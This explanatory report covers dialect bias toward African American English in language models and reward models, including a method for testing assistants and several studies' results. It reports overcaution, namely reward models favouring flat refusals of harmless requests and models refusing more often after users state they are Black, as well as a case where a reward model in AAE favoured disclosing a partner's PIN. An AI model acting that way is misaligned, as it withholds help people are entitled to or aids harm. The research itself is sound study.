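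All of those models are old now, and the matched tweets have a flaw. Harvey and colleagues point out that the paid workers who translated the AAE tweets into SAE had instructions to fix punctuation, remove emoticons and expand abbreviations. Many also removed swear words, although they were supposed to keep most of them. The AAE tweet contained more common swear words than its SAE partner over 10 percent of the time. In one case, a tweet that ended in a crude insult became a mild remark about men and pain, so it would be correct for a model to rate the original as ruder.

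*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 pairs from the same collection to test three newer models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and a small GPT-4 model. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, laziness and politeness. The paper reports the difference between each trait's SAE and AAE ratings in standard deviations, where 0.8 or more counts as a large effect.

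When the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated the SAE tweets as more articulate, with effects between 0.59 and 0.69. They rated the dialects almost equally on determination, with effects below 0.2. When they saw both tweets in a pair together, the differences mostly grew. DeepSeek-V3's effects increased by about half on average and became large for every trait except determination. Some versions of Llama did not show the same increase.

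This matters most when a model ranks people, for example by comparing two job applications. A chatbot usually talks to one user at a time, which is closer to the test with single tweets. The flaw in the pairs may also matter more in a direct comparison, because missing punctuation and extra swearing stand out beside a tidier version. So the study is good evidence that comparison makes models harsher toward the AAE tweets, but we can't tell from it how much of that harshness is due to dialect.

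A related test checked for differences introduced by translation. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) had six models label the sentiment of social media posts in AAE, in SAE translations, and in a version translated back into AAE. It kept only the posts for which a model gave both AAE versions the same label. For 13 to 48 percent of these posts, depending on the model, the SAE version still got a different label. An assistant that misjudges a user's mood this often could apologize to someone who is joking or miss that someone is upset. The test doesn't rule out that the SAE translations lost some of the original feeling.

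Naming the dialect can increase bias. When DeepSeek-V3 and the small GPT-4 model compared paired tweets, telling them which tweet was in AAE widened the differences between their ratings of the two. This is surprising because developers train models to avoid open prejudice, and Hofmann and colleagues had found hidden prejudice to be the bigger problem. When the models rated tweets one at a time, though, labels made DeepSeek-V3 and Llama slightly less biased. Kondapally and colleagues also tried training Llama to give both tweets in a pair the same ratings, which reduced the differences on some traits and increased them on others.

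*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldaías, 2026) compared users who write in a dialect with users who state their identity. When a prompt included a statement such as "I am Black", the odds that a model would refuse to answer rose to five times what they had been, and the answers it did give were less similar to a reference text from Wikipedia. When the prompt was in AAE or Singlish, with no statement of identity, the models almost never refused.

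Haq and Saldaías regard the second result as a safety problem, because a model may answer harmful requests written in dialect and give users offensive answers on subjects such as politics and religion. Whether it is a problem depends on what the users asked. If a model refuses an ordinary question about religion because the user is Black, the refusal is a mistake, and the AAE writer who gets an answer is better off. Similarity to Wikipedia is also a rough measure of quality, since a good answer can use different words.

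Their warning about memory is more convincing. Many assistants carry facts about a user from one chat to the next, so someone who mentions being Black once could get more refusals long afterward without knowing why. An assistant that guessed a user's race from habitual "be" and saved the guess could also refuse that user more often, even if they had never mentioned race.

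## How to test whether dialect speakers get equal help

Researchers have measured dialect gaps from less than one point to more than ten, partly because they produced their dialect text in different ways. A developer testing an assistant on African American English (AAE) must also choose how to produce the dialect text. The test has four steps: collect matched pairs, decide what to measure in the replies, compare the replies pair by pair, and rule out explanations other than dialect.

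### Step 1: Collect matched pairs

A developer can convert a sentence from Standard American English (SAE) to AAE with a program that applies grammar rules, or have a language model or an AAE speaker rewrite it. The developer can also start with a real message from an AAE speaker and have someone translate it into SAE. The table gives invented examples of what each method might pair with "My heat keeps going out, and my baby is sick. What should I tell the landlord?"

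| Method | AAE version |
|---|---|
| Grammar rules | My heat keep going out, and my baby sick. What should I tell da landlord? |
| Language model | Yo, my heat keep goin' out and my baby sick. What I'm 'posed to tell da landlord? |
| AAE speaker | My heat be going out and my baby sick. What should I tell the landlord? |
| Real message, translated into SAE | heat be going out n my baby sick smh what should i tell the landlord |

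The first version uses the rules for 11 features of AAE in *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022), along with the paper's dictionary of 1,988 word pairs from tweets, which includes "da" for "the". Habitual "be" is not one of the 11 features, so the program never writes "be going out". Three AAE speakers from Atlanta judged each of 2,556 rewritten sentences. For every rule they checked, a majority accepted the result at least 91 percent of the time, but all three accepted it much less often. Ziems and colleagues found that the speakers disagreed more about what a person could say in a given social setting than about grammar.

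*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to 189 features and 50 dialects, using a database compiled by linguists. Wherever a rule could apply in a sentence, the program applies it every time if the feature is obligatory in the dialect, 60 percent of the time if it is moderately common and 30 percent if it is rare. Native speakers checked 92 of the rules, and each was right more than 81 percent of the time. But errors add up when several rules change the same sentence, and only 66.1 percent of the rewrites into Indian English were accurate. Only one of the 72 people who checked the rules spoke urban AAE.

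Multi-VALUE also leaves out vocabulary, and its database describes speech, so its spellings may not match how people type. Some of the features are out of date. In an example from Oh and colleagues, a language model applying rules from the same database to produce Irish English turned "Do you have any tips" into "Thou have any tips", which Irish annotators called archaic.

A language model usually writes more fluently than these programs. In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o three example sentences in each dialect and had it rewrite questions from 12 existing tests. For a logic puzzle about fruit that contains vitamin C, Multi-VALUE's AAE version begins "All red fruits that which is growing in Ben's yard are containing", while GPT-4o wrote "All da red fruits growin' in Ben's yard got some Vitamin C". GPT-4o's sentence is easier to read, but "da" and "growin'" only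 imitate an accent. Two of the three AAE examples it was given contained similar respellings.

The three Jamaican examples were close to standard written English, yet GPT-4o produced phrases such as "di people dem weh live inna Lawton Park", so it must have relied mostly on patterns it already associated with Jamaican speech. When it rewrote a math problem in Indian English, it also changed dollars to rupees and cents to paise. The answer stays the same, but if a model gets the new version wrong, the developer can't tell whether the dialect or the currency caused the mistake.

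Gupta and colleagues then made the test harder by removing rewrites that were too similar to the SAE originals. This took out 60 percent of the Indian English versions of one set of yes-or-no questions. But many people who write Indian English do write sentences close to SAE, so the remaining questions differ from SAE more than their requests usually do. The filter also left AAE versions of only 26 of the 164 coding problems. Llama 3's SAE score on the coding problems was 83.54 percent, which matches 137 solved out of 164, so the study seems to have compared 26 problems in AAE with all 164 in SAE. A developer who removes a rewrite should also remove its SAE original.

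AAE speakers can supply idioms and catch unnatural sentences, but they also have their own habits of phrasing. Of the 13 writers behind ReDial, the reasoning test by Lin and colleagues, 11 gave details about themselves. Those 11 were 23 to 35 years old, nine were men, and all had degrees. Older speakers might phrase the same problems differently.

Studies disagree on whether rule-based text makes the gap look too large or too small. On a reading test, the older model BERT scored 77.2 in SAE, 70.8 on Multi-VALUE's Indian English, and 72.3 after native speakers corrected the program's sentences, so the uncorrected text overstated the loss. Lin and colleagues generally found the opposite for AAE, where human rewrites lowered accuracy more than rule-based ones. The results probably differ because the Indian English speakers only repaired the program's sentences, while the ReDial writers could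 rephrase freely.

Real messages avoid the problem of invented dialect, but the translator may tidy them. If the translator adds punctuation to the SAE version of the tenant's message and drops "smh" (short for "shaking my head"), the pair differs in more than dialect. De Timmerman and colleagues add that most collections of real AAE come from social media or hip-hop lyrics, where people often perform for an audience. A developer could instead describe a situation to AAE speakers, ask them to write to the assistant in their own words, and have a translator keep their typos and tone in the SAE version. Rule-based text would still help identify which grammatical features cause trouble.

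Whatever the method, people need to check that both versions mean the same thing, because software can help detect only large differences. Yang used a model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. AAE tweets and their SAE rewrites averaged 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. But SAE tweets with some letters swapped scored 0.956 against the originals, so the score evidently reflects spelling as well as meaning.

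### Step 2: Decide what to measure

Accuracy is enough to score answers to a math problem, but the tenant's question has no single right answer. For questions like this, the developer can write a checklist before seeing any replies. A complete reply might tell the tenant to write to the landlord, list the dates when the heat failed, mention the baby, ask for a repair date, and contact the housing authority if nothing happens. Completeness is the share of these items that a reply covers. If the assistant assumes there was only one outage, its reply will probably omit the dates and score lower.

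The developer should count refusals of ordinary requests and, separately, answers to requests that the assistant ought to refuse. If only refusals were counted, an assistant that answered everything would look perfectly fair. Unrequested corrections include comments on the user's wording as well as rewrites of it. Telling the tenant that "be going out" is a relaxed way of saying "is going out" would count, and the explanation would also be inaccurate.

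Length and reading level are easy to calculate, but they depend on how the developer asks for an explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 reasoned before answering, its explanations for AAE questions scored 5.0 points higher on reading ease than those for SAE questions. When it answered first and justified the answer afterward, the difference was 9.7 points. The test should therefore use the same order as the product. If the easier explanation covers everything on the checklist, the AAE user has probably lost nothing.

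No formula can measure condescension or stereotyping, so native speakers have to rate them, as they did for ChatGPT's replies. The same people should rate the replies to both versions of a request. If they see the AAE message above both replies, they can't easily tell which reply answered the SAE version. Native speakers should also help write the questions that raters answer. The Atlanta speakers objected to the word "acceptability" because it recalled a long history of people calling AAE improper, so Ziems and colleagues instead asked whether the words "make sense".

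Developers often use another language model to grade replies because human grading is slow. But the judge may misread AAE the same way the assistant does. If both models interpret "My heat be going out" as one outage instead of repeated outages, the judge will give full marks to advice about one outage.

A model used as a judge may also favor writing like its own. In EnDive, GPT-4o wrote the dialect text, rated its fluency, and was one of three models that compared it with Multi-VALUE's. GPT-4o chose its own versions at least 73 percent of the time in every reported comparison, covering four of the study's five dialects. Those choices may have been right, since the other two models agreed and many of Multi-VALUE's sentences are badly garbled. But the native speakers in the study rated only GPT-4o's text, so the models' preferences can't be checked against human ones.

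To test a judge, the developer can show it the same reply twice, once with the AAE message and once with the SAE message. If the scores differ, the judge is reacting to the user's dialect. AAE speakers should also grade a sample of the replies, because a judge that misreads the AAE message could still give both the same score.

### Step 3: Compare the replies pair by pair

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 pairs and gets the following results. The numbers are invented.

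| | Correct in AAE | Wrong in AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in SAE | 760 | 90 |
| Wrong in SAE | 50 | 100 |

The assistant gets 850 questions right in SAE and 810 in AAE, so the dialect gap is 4 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could easily explain it. The test uses only the pairs in which one version was right and the other wrong:

statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of questions answered correctly only in SAE, and c is the number answered correctly only in AAE. If dialect made no difference, these 140 pairs should split roughly 70 to 70. They split 90 to 50, so the statistic is 40² / 140, or about 11.4. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, and a value as high as 11.4 less than once in 1,000 tests. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.7 to 6.3 points. With 100 pairs in total and a split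 of 9 to 5, the gap would still be 4 points, but the statistic would be 1.1.

The averages, 85 and 81 percent, don't show that the assistant answered 50 questions correctly only in AAE. They would be the same if it had answered 40 questions correctly only in SAE and none only in AAE. The change of dialect would then affect 40 answers, always for the worse. In the invented results it affects 140, and 50 of those are better in AAE. This matters when the developer looks for a solution, because translating every AAE message perfectly into SAE before answering would fix 90 answers but break 50.

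Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave GPT-4o mini exam questions converted to AAE by rule. Its average score fell by only 2.3 points, but it missed 7.7 percent of the questions it had answered correctly in SAE. Per 1,000 questions, it lost roughly 55 correct answers and gained 32.

Some of these changes would happen even if the dialect stayed the same, because models can answer the same question differently each time. Asking every SAE question twice shows how often this happens. Random changes go in both directions about equally, so they add to both the 90 and the 50 but do not explain the gap between them.

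McNemar's test works for any yes-or-no outcome, including refusals and corrections. For reading scores and ratings, the developer can calculate the difference within each pair and average those differences. Testing many outcomes makes a false alarm more likely, so Lin and colleagues used the Holm-Bonferroni method. With six outcomes, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 divided by six, the next smallest below 0.05 divided by five, and so on until one fails. The p-value for the 4-point gap would be well below the first threshold.

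### Step 4: Rule out other explanations

AAE versions are often longer and chattier than the matching SAE versions, and have more typos. To separate these differences from dialect, the developer can write extra SAE versions. One might have as many typos as the AAE message. Another might be equally informal, such as "hey so my heat keeps going out and my baby's sick, what do i tell the landlord". A third might add words that don't change the meaning until the lengths match. If the assistant got 83 percent right in informal SAE, compared with 85 percent in ordinary SAE and 81 percent in AAE, informality could account for about half of the gap.

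Typos should also be tested in AAE, where they may do more harm. Pan and colleagues suspect that typos and dialect together reduce accuracy more than their own typo-free test showed. Instructions on how to format the answer should be identical in both versions. The ReDial writers put these into AAE as well, so a model could solve a problem and still be marked wrong for its formatting.

Controls can also remove too much. "Finna" is part of African American English (AAE), so a developer who controls for it as informality will underestimate the effect of dialect. It is better to report the gap with and without controls. The controlled gap helps engineers find the cause, but the full gap is closer to what users experience because it includes the bad advice AAE speakers get when they use common AAE phrases.

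### Separate scores for help and style

Measures of help do not always improve together. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to pay attention to readability, the difference in reading ease fell from 8.0 to 2.7 points, but the accuracy gap hardly changed, from 10.7 to 9.9. Telling it to recognize the dialect cut the accuracy gap to 6.9 points, partly because accuracy in SAE fell slightly. A developer who reported only the gap would count that drop in SAE accuracy as progress, so accuracy in both SAE and the dialect belongs in the results.

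Combining help and style in one score would cause a bigger problem, because an assistant could score higher while giving AAE users more wrong answers. Suppose one assistant answers 85 percent of questions correctly in both dialects and always replies in SAE. A second assistant also gets 85 percent right in SAE but only 75 percent in AAE, and it replies in AAE to 60 percent of AAE messages. If the developer averages AAE accuracy with the share of AAE messages answered in AAE, the first assistant scores 42.5 and the second scores 67.5.

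The first assistant passes a test of equal help even though it doesn't match the user's dialect, while an assistant that answers the tenant in fluent AAE but misses the recurring fault fails. Developers can measure matching with a convergence ratio, such as the one Kou and colleagues used, but a high ratio is not necessarily good, because speakers may not want an assistant to copy their grammar. A style score should therefore measure how closely replies follow the style users have asked for, which for many will be plain SAE.

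## How reward models score African American English

A reward model gives each reply a single score that combines how helpful, safe and well written it is. Developers train an assistant to write replies that score highly. This could harm users who write in African American English (AAE) in two ways. The reward model could score AAE replies lower than matching replies in Standard American English (SAE), which would train the assistant to avoid AAE. It could also judge less accurately which reply is better when the conversation is in AAE, which would train the assistant to give AAE users worse help.

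### How a reward model learns from pairs of replies

Developers usually build a reward model by modifying an existing language model to output a number instead of the next word. They train it on preference data, in which each item has a prompt and two replies, one marked as better. Paid annotators usually choose the better reply, but for some datasets developers assume that a stronger model's reply is better than a weaker model's.

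The standard way to learn from these pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here r(x, A) is the score for reply A to prompt x, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which always lies between 0 and 1. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 1 and 3 give the same result as scores of 101 and 103. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A reply that scores 2 points higher has an 88 percent chance.

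During training, the reward model's error on each pair is:

loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

The loss falls as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's. It is 2.13 if the winner is 2 points behind, 0.69 if the scores are equal and 0.13 if the winner is 2 points ahead. Training adjusts the model a little at a time to lower the average loss.

This formula doesn't record why a reply won. Suppose an annotator compares two answers to the tenant with the failing heat. One is in SAE and says to list the dates, and the other is in AAE and leaves them out. If the annotator picks the SAE answer, the training loss is the same whether they chose it for the dates or the dialect. The method also doesn't allow ties, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a limitation, so an annotator who thinks two answers in different dialects are equally good can't record that.

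Training could separate dialect from quality if the preference data contained many AAE replies, some preferred and some rejected. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) ran a dialect classifier on the public preference data behind 13 reward models, sampling up to 30,000 items from each collection. The average AAE score was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for real AAE posts and speech. AAE is therefore probably rare in this data, but the scores can't be read as percentages of AAE text. The classifier was trained on tweets, so its scores may also reflect subject and tone, and SAE translations of the real AAE texts still scored 0.19.

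Where preference data gives little guidance, a reward model may keep the biases of the language model it was built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same comparisons, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored forms of "Freedom" highest. In the researchers' own reward models, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mostly remove this kind of difference between Gemma and Llama, and that was not enough to remove it between Qwen and the other two. The paper didn't study dialect, but the prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found in language models could persist in the same way.

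### How a small gap in scores changes the assistant

Christian and colleagues also give the formula for the assistant that this training aims to produce:

new probability of a reply = old probability × exp(β × score) / Z

The number β sets how strongly the scores count, and Z makes the probabilities of all possible replies to the prompt add up to 1. For two replies to the same prompt, Z cancels out:

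new odds = old odds × exp(β × gap in scores)

Suppose the assistant at first answers the tenant in SAE 80 percent of the time and in AAE 20 percent of the time. The reward model scores the SAE reply 0.7 points higher. If β is 1, the odds in favor of SAE double, and the share of AAE replies falls to about 11 percent. If β is 5, the odds increase 33-fold, and the share falls below 1 percent. Real training only approximates this calculation, but an assistant could stop writing AAE in this way without anyone deciding that it should.

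Score differences between prompts don't affect what the assistant learns. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal assistant. If a reward model took 3 points off every reply to an AAE user, the assistant would still learn the same thing.

Preference training is largely about style, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), so it is a likely place for an assistant's dialect to be settled. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, where a correct solution earns the reward.

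### Seventeen reward models tested in AAE

Mire and colleagues tested 17 publicly available reward models with about 2 to 20 billion parameters. Twelve output a score directly. The other five were chat models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which have no separate reward model. Their score for a reply is the logarithm of the factor by which DPO changed the reply's probability.

The test items came from RewardBench, a standard collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse reply. Mire and colleagues removed items containing code, which left 1,843 of 2,985. They then rewrote the prompts and both replies into AAE by applying ten grammar rules from VALUE, followed by ten rules from another program, PhonATe, which respells words to show AAE pronunciation.

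The first test measured how often each reward model scored the better reply higher. The models averaged 78 percent in SAE and 74 percent in AAE. All 17 did worse in AAE, by 1 to 7 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. The most accurate model in SAE, InternLM2 20B, fell from 89 to 85 percent.

Some of the mistakes concerned safety. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model scored a refusal higher than the reply "1234" in SAE but lower in AAE. In other cases, refusals of harmless requests scored too high. In AAE, a flat refusal outscored a definition of identity theft, and another outscored a sympathetic reply to someone asking where to have a sick dog put down.

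Mire and colleagues then tested whether reward models favor replies in the user's dialect. They compared SAE and AAE versions of the same reply after an SAE prompt and again after an AAE prompt. For the tenant's question, a reward model might give these invented scores:

| | Reply in SAE | Reply in AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in SAE | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Prompt in AAE | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The SAE reply scores 0.8 points higher than the AAE reply after the SAE prompt and 0.7 points higher after the AAE prompt. If this reward model rewarded mirroring, the AAE reply would be ahead in the bottom row. Writing the prompt in AAE narrows the gap by only 0.1 points. The drop from 2.0 to 1.7 doesn't matter for training, because the assistant chooses its reply and not the user's prompt.

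To combine the results for all the items, Mire and colleagues used Cohen's *d*. For paired scores, it is usually calculated this way:

d = average difference / standard deviation of the differences

If the AAE reply scored 0.7 points lower on average than the SAE reply after AAE prompts, and the differences had a standard deviation of 1, *d* would be −0.7. Dividing the average difference by the standard deviation allows comparisons between reward models that use different scales. If the differences follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.34 means that the SAE reply scored higher in about 63 percent of pairs, and a *d* of −0.85 means that it scored higher in about 80 percent.

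All 17 reward models scored SAE replies higher than AAE replies, both after AAE prompts (|*d*| from 0.34 to 0.85) and after SAE prompts (|*d*| from 0.39 to 0.96). The prompt's dialect made little difference, though in 13 of the 17 models the preference for SAE replies was slightly weaker after AAE prompts.

Mire and colleagues also compared matched SAE and AAE texts without considering whether the reply matched the prompt. They used the rewritten RewardBench replies and 2,365 human-written pairs. The table shows seven of the 17 models, including the highest and lowest in each *d* column. In the two columns comparing texts, a positive *d* means SAE scored higher. In the last column, a negative *d* means the SAE reply scored higher after an AAE prompt.

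| Reward model | Accuracy in SAE | Change in AAE, in points | *d*, rewritten replies | *d*, human-written texts | *d*, mirroring an AAE prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 20B | 89% | −4 | 0.78 | −0.05 | −0.69 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 88% | −5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | −0.58 |
| Eurus 7B | 80% | −4 | 0.98 | 0.16 | −0.85 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 79% | −2 | 1.03 | 0.08 | −0.75 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 74% | −5 | 0.47 | −0.65 | −0.47 |
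| Gemma 2B | 71% | −2 | 0.58 | −0.17 | −0.34 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 70% | −6 | 0.44 | 0.34 | −0.41 |

Of all 17 models, RM-Mistral had the largest gap in scores between SAE replies and replies rewritten in AAE, yet its accuracy fell by only 2 points, which could be due to chance. Qwen1.5 had the smallest gap but lost 6 points. A reward model can evidently score AAE replies lower and still pick the better of two AAE replies nearly as often as it does with SAE replies.

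### Was it the dialect or the rewriting?

On the rewritten data, every model scored SAE replies higher, with effect sizes (*d*) from 0.44 to 1.03. On the human-written pairs, six models scored SAE significantly higher, nine scored AAE significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. If the models simply penalized AAE, they should have scored the human-written AAE lower too.

Errors in the rewriting probably explain part of the difference. In one example from Mire and colleagues, "other types of financial crimes" becomes "other tops of financial crimes", which nobody who speaks AAE would write. In another, a model that "cannot fulfill that request" now "cannot fulfill no request", which in AAE means that it can't fulfill any request, not just that one. A good reward model should score both lower, just as it should score garbled SAE lower.

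AAE speakers had checked each program separately. They rated PhonATe's rewrites 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. Running one program after the other gives each sentence more chances to go wrong. The rewritten replies also averaged an AAE score of only 0.10 on the dialect classifier, much closer to the 0.06 for the originals than to the 0.39 for real AAE.

The original replies also had an advantage unrelated to dialect. Language models wrote many of them, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that reward models can favor phrasing familiar from the models they were built on. Rewriting a reply by rule makes its phrasing less familiar. Mire and colleagues did not include SAE replies with similar misspellings, which they would have needed to measure how much of the gap comes from dialect.

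The human-written pairs avoid the garbling but have other problems. Most are tweets, which aren't replies to anything, so Mire and colleagues left the prompt empty. A reward model learns from prompts paired with replies, so it's unclear what its score means without a prompt. The tweets also come from the collection in which the SAE translators often removed swear words and fixed punctuation. Those edits should have raised the SAE scores, which makes it more surprising that nine models favored the AAE versions.

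The three models that most favored human-written African American English (AAE) were all chat models trained with DPO. So was Qwen1.5, which most favored Standard American English, so the scoring method doesn't explain why the models' preferences differed. At most, these pairs show that AAE wording doesn't automatically lower a score.

### Low scores for AAE replies may suit many users

If a reward model scores well-written African American English (AAE) replies below matching Standard American English (SAE) ones, it steers the assistant toward SAE, which is what many AAE speakers want from a chatbot. Mire and colleagues acknowledge this preference by citing ratings that Finch and colleagues collected, but they treat the lower scores as bias and argue that this bias makes the assistant's implied persona white.

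If so, the agreement is probably an accident. Developers publish little about who judged the replies in preference data, and there is no sign that they asked AAE speakers which dialect they wanted in replies. The preference also varies between people and settings, while these reward models favored SAE replies in general. A user who asks for AAE should get it, but a reward model that scores AAE lower might favor an assistant that ignores the request. Mire and colleagues didn't test prompts that ask for a dialect, so the size of this problem is unknown.

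The loss of accuracy is a fault in a reward model even if every AAE speaker wants replies in SAE. Someone who asks for a partner's PIN in AAE should be no more likely to get it than someone who asks in SAE, and someone whose dog is dying needs the same help in any dialect.

The 4-point average may still be too high or too low, because the rules sometimes made only one of the two replies harder to read. In the example with the PIN, they garbled the refusal but had nothing to change in "1234". In a division problem, they turned the correct reply, "The result of 45 divided by 9 is 5", into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", while the wrong reply stayed "22.5". The rules had removed the "is" that separated the two numbers. A reward model should still have preferred the correct reply, even though it was harder to read.

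Mire and colleagues also changed the prompt and both replies together. When an AAE speaker uses an assistant that writes SAE, the reward model compares two SAE replies to an AAE prompt. Mire and colleagues do not report accuracy on that combination, which would show more directly whether training gives AAE users worse help and couldn't be affected by garbled replies.

### Rewording also confuses reward models in SAE

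Reward models make more mistakes after many kinds of rewording. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which reply is better. InternLM2 20B, which lost 4 points in AAE in the other study, lost 8 points when a language model paraphrased the prompt and replies in ordinary English, and 6 when about three in ten words were missing a letter. The two studies used different parts of RewardBench, so the losses are only roughly comparable, but the loss in AAE is not unusually large.

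That makes deliberate-looking prejudice a less likely explanation for the lost accuracy, but the problem is no less unfair. Someone who writes SAE may occasionally phrase a request in a way that makes a reward model less accurate, while an AAE speaker's ordinary grammar can do so in message after message.

Wu and colleagues partly remedied the problem by training a reward model to give each reply and its paraphrase similar scores. They added a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between the two scores. On everyday chat items, the loss of accuracy from all the alterations fell from 15.3 points to 7.9. Accuracy on the unaltered items also fell, from 93.6 to 90.5 percent.

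A developer could use AAE versions in place of the paraphrases. But making AAE and SAE replies score the same would also stop the reward model from favoring SAE replies, and some users want replies in SAE. To improve only how the model judges AAE conversations, a developer could vary just the prompts. Wu and colleagues tried paraphrasing prompts in early experiments, and it worked less well.

More AAE in preference data might also help, although the evidence that its scarcity causes the mistakes is weak. Among the 13 reward models with public data, the one whose data scored highest for AAE (0.08) lost only 1 point of accuracy, which fits the explanation. But a model whose data scored 0.07 lost 7 points, and one whose data scored 0.05 lost 2. The scores are all too low and too close together to show whether scarcity is the cause.

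### Gaps that change direction

Yang tested ten newer reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, in a different way. Each model scored the correct answer to a ReDial reasoning problem twice, once after the SAE version of the problem and once after the AAE version. The answer itself stayed the same. Yang then calculated:

gap = score after the SAE problem − score after the AAE problem

Of the ten reward models, five gave significantly higher scores after SAE problems, three after AAE problems, and two showed no significant difference. The direction also varied by subject. On average, scores were higher after SAE problems for coding (+0.43) and after AAE problems for planning (−0.14), with smaller gaps for logic (−0.08) and math (+0.04, not significant). All of these effects were small (*d* ≤ 0.25). GPT-4o had lost the most accuracy in AAE on planning, so a subject can be harder for an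 assistant in AAE without getting lower scores from reward models.

Of two reward models from the research institute Ai2, the one built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored answers higher after SAE problems (a gap of +0.41), and the one built on the instruction-tuned version scored them higher after AAE problems (a gap of −0.19). Instruction tuning apparently reversed the gap. This fits the finding that reward models keep some biases of the models they start from, but it is only one pair. Several other reward models built on instruction-tuned models scored answers higher after SAE problems, so instruction tuning doesn't reliably make reward models score answers higher after AAE problems.

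It is also hard to tell from these gaps what an assistant would learn, because Yang changed only the prompt. Suppose a reward model gives a correct answer 3 points and a wrong one 1 point when the problem is in SAE. If it gives them 2 and 0 when the problem is in AAE, Yang's gap is 1, but the correct answer is still 2 points ahead and training is unaffected. If it gives them 2 and 1, the gap is also 1, but the correct answer's lead has halved. Yang would have had to score wrong answers as well to tell these cases apart.

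Yang also scored individual tokens as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. Some tokens appeared only in AAE texts, such as "lil", and others only in the matching SAE texts, such as "Calculate". Nine of the ten reward models gave the AAE-only tokens higher scores on average, and the average *d* across all ten was 0.24 in favor of those tokens.

Yang takes this as evidence that reward models don't penalize AAE words as such, and that any penalty depends on context. The first claim is reasonable. But "Calculate" would be a strange answer to the question in any dialect, and the two lists of tokens differ in subject and tone as well as dialect. The test doesn't show that a reward model would score "lil" highly in, for example, a reply about a broken heater.

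### Is there a uniform penalty?

Together, these results show that reward models don't always penalize AAE. The same 17 models that scored rewritten AAE replies lower split almost evenly on AAE that people had written, and the dialect that Yang's ten models favored depended on the subject. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that reward models usually score a fluent SAE reply above a rule-generated AAE version of it, even if the user wrote in AAE. This comparison matters most for training because the prompt is the same for both replies, but it is also the most likely to be distorted by rewriting errors. Mire and colleagues suggest collecting matched prompts and replies written by AAE speakers, which would show how much of the gap remains without those errors.

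A reward model's average score can hide bias. A model that scored SAE higher for coding and AAE higher for planning could look neutral overall and still push an assistant in different directions on the two subjects. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) found that overall scores for social bias can hide opposite tendencies like these, and that performance on standard benchmarks is only inconsistently related to how a reward model handles social questions. In the table of seven models, for example, InternLM2 20B, the most accurate of all 17 in SAE, favored SAE replies to AAE prompts more strongly than Gemma 2B, one of the least accurate, did. Developers therefore can't rely on benchmark scores to choose a reward model that treats AAE well.

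## Training a model to answer in the user's variety

Reward models usually score a fluent reply in Standard American English (SAE) above the same reply converted by rules into African American English (AAE), so preference training probably moves assistants toward SAE. Kou and colleagues checked this by testing models after each stage of training. They also tried to train a model to reply in dialect to users who write in dialect and in SAE to everyone else.

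Most developers publish only the finished assistant, but the team could also get intermediate versions of ten models. These ten are less varied than they might seem, because nine come from the research institute Ai2 and four of those nine are different sizes of one model, OLMo-2.

### Measuring convergence toward a dialect

The test began with 287 requests in SAE. The team used grammar rules and word lists to turn each one into AAE, Singlish, Nigerian Pidgin, Appalachian English, British English and Australian English, and into more formal and less formal SAE. One AAE request mentions a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies", where the SAE version has "keeps".

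To score a text, a program finds the places where a dialect form was possible and counts how often the writer used it:

density = dialect forms / (dialect forms + standard forms used where a dialect form was possible)

A message with one "ain't" and one "isn't" has a density of 0.5. The convergence ratio then compares how much the replies differ with how much the requests differ:

convergence ratio = (density of replies to dialect requests − density of replies to SAE twins) / (density of dialect requests − density of SAE twins)

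Suppose an AAE request has a density of 0.5 and its SAE twin has a density of 0, and the assistant's replies have densities of 0.1 and 0. The ratio is 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2, so the replies differ a fifth as much as the requests do. If the assistant put the same amount of AAE into both replies, the ratio would be 0, because it would not be responding to the user's dialect. The program ignores quotations and any run of four words that also appears in the request, so an assistant gets no credit for repeating the user's phrases.

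The ratio for AAE counts only five features: "ain't", "done" for completed actions, "finna" or "gon", multiple negation and "y'all". It doesn't count habitual "be", and the team left out missing "is" and missing "-s" because their program kept reporting these in replies to SAE requests. A reply telling the tenant to "tell the landlord the heat be going out" and "say your baby sick" would therefore count as having no AAE. Earlier studies that counted other features also found very little AAE in default replies, so the low scores are probably right, but the ratio could miss a model that used only habitual "be".

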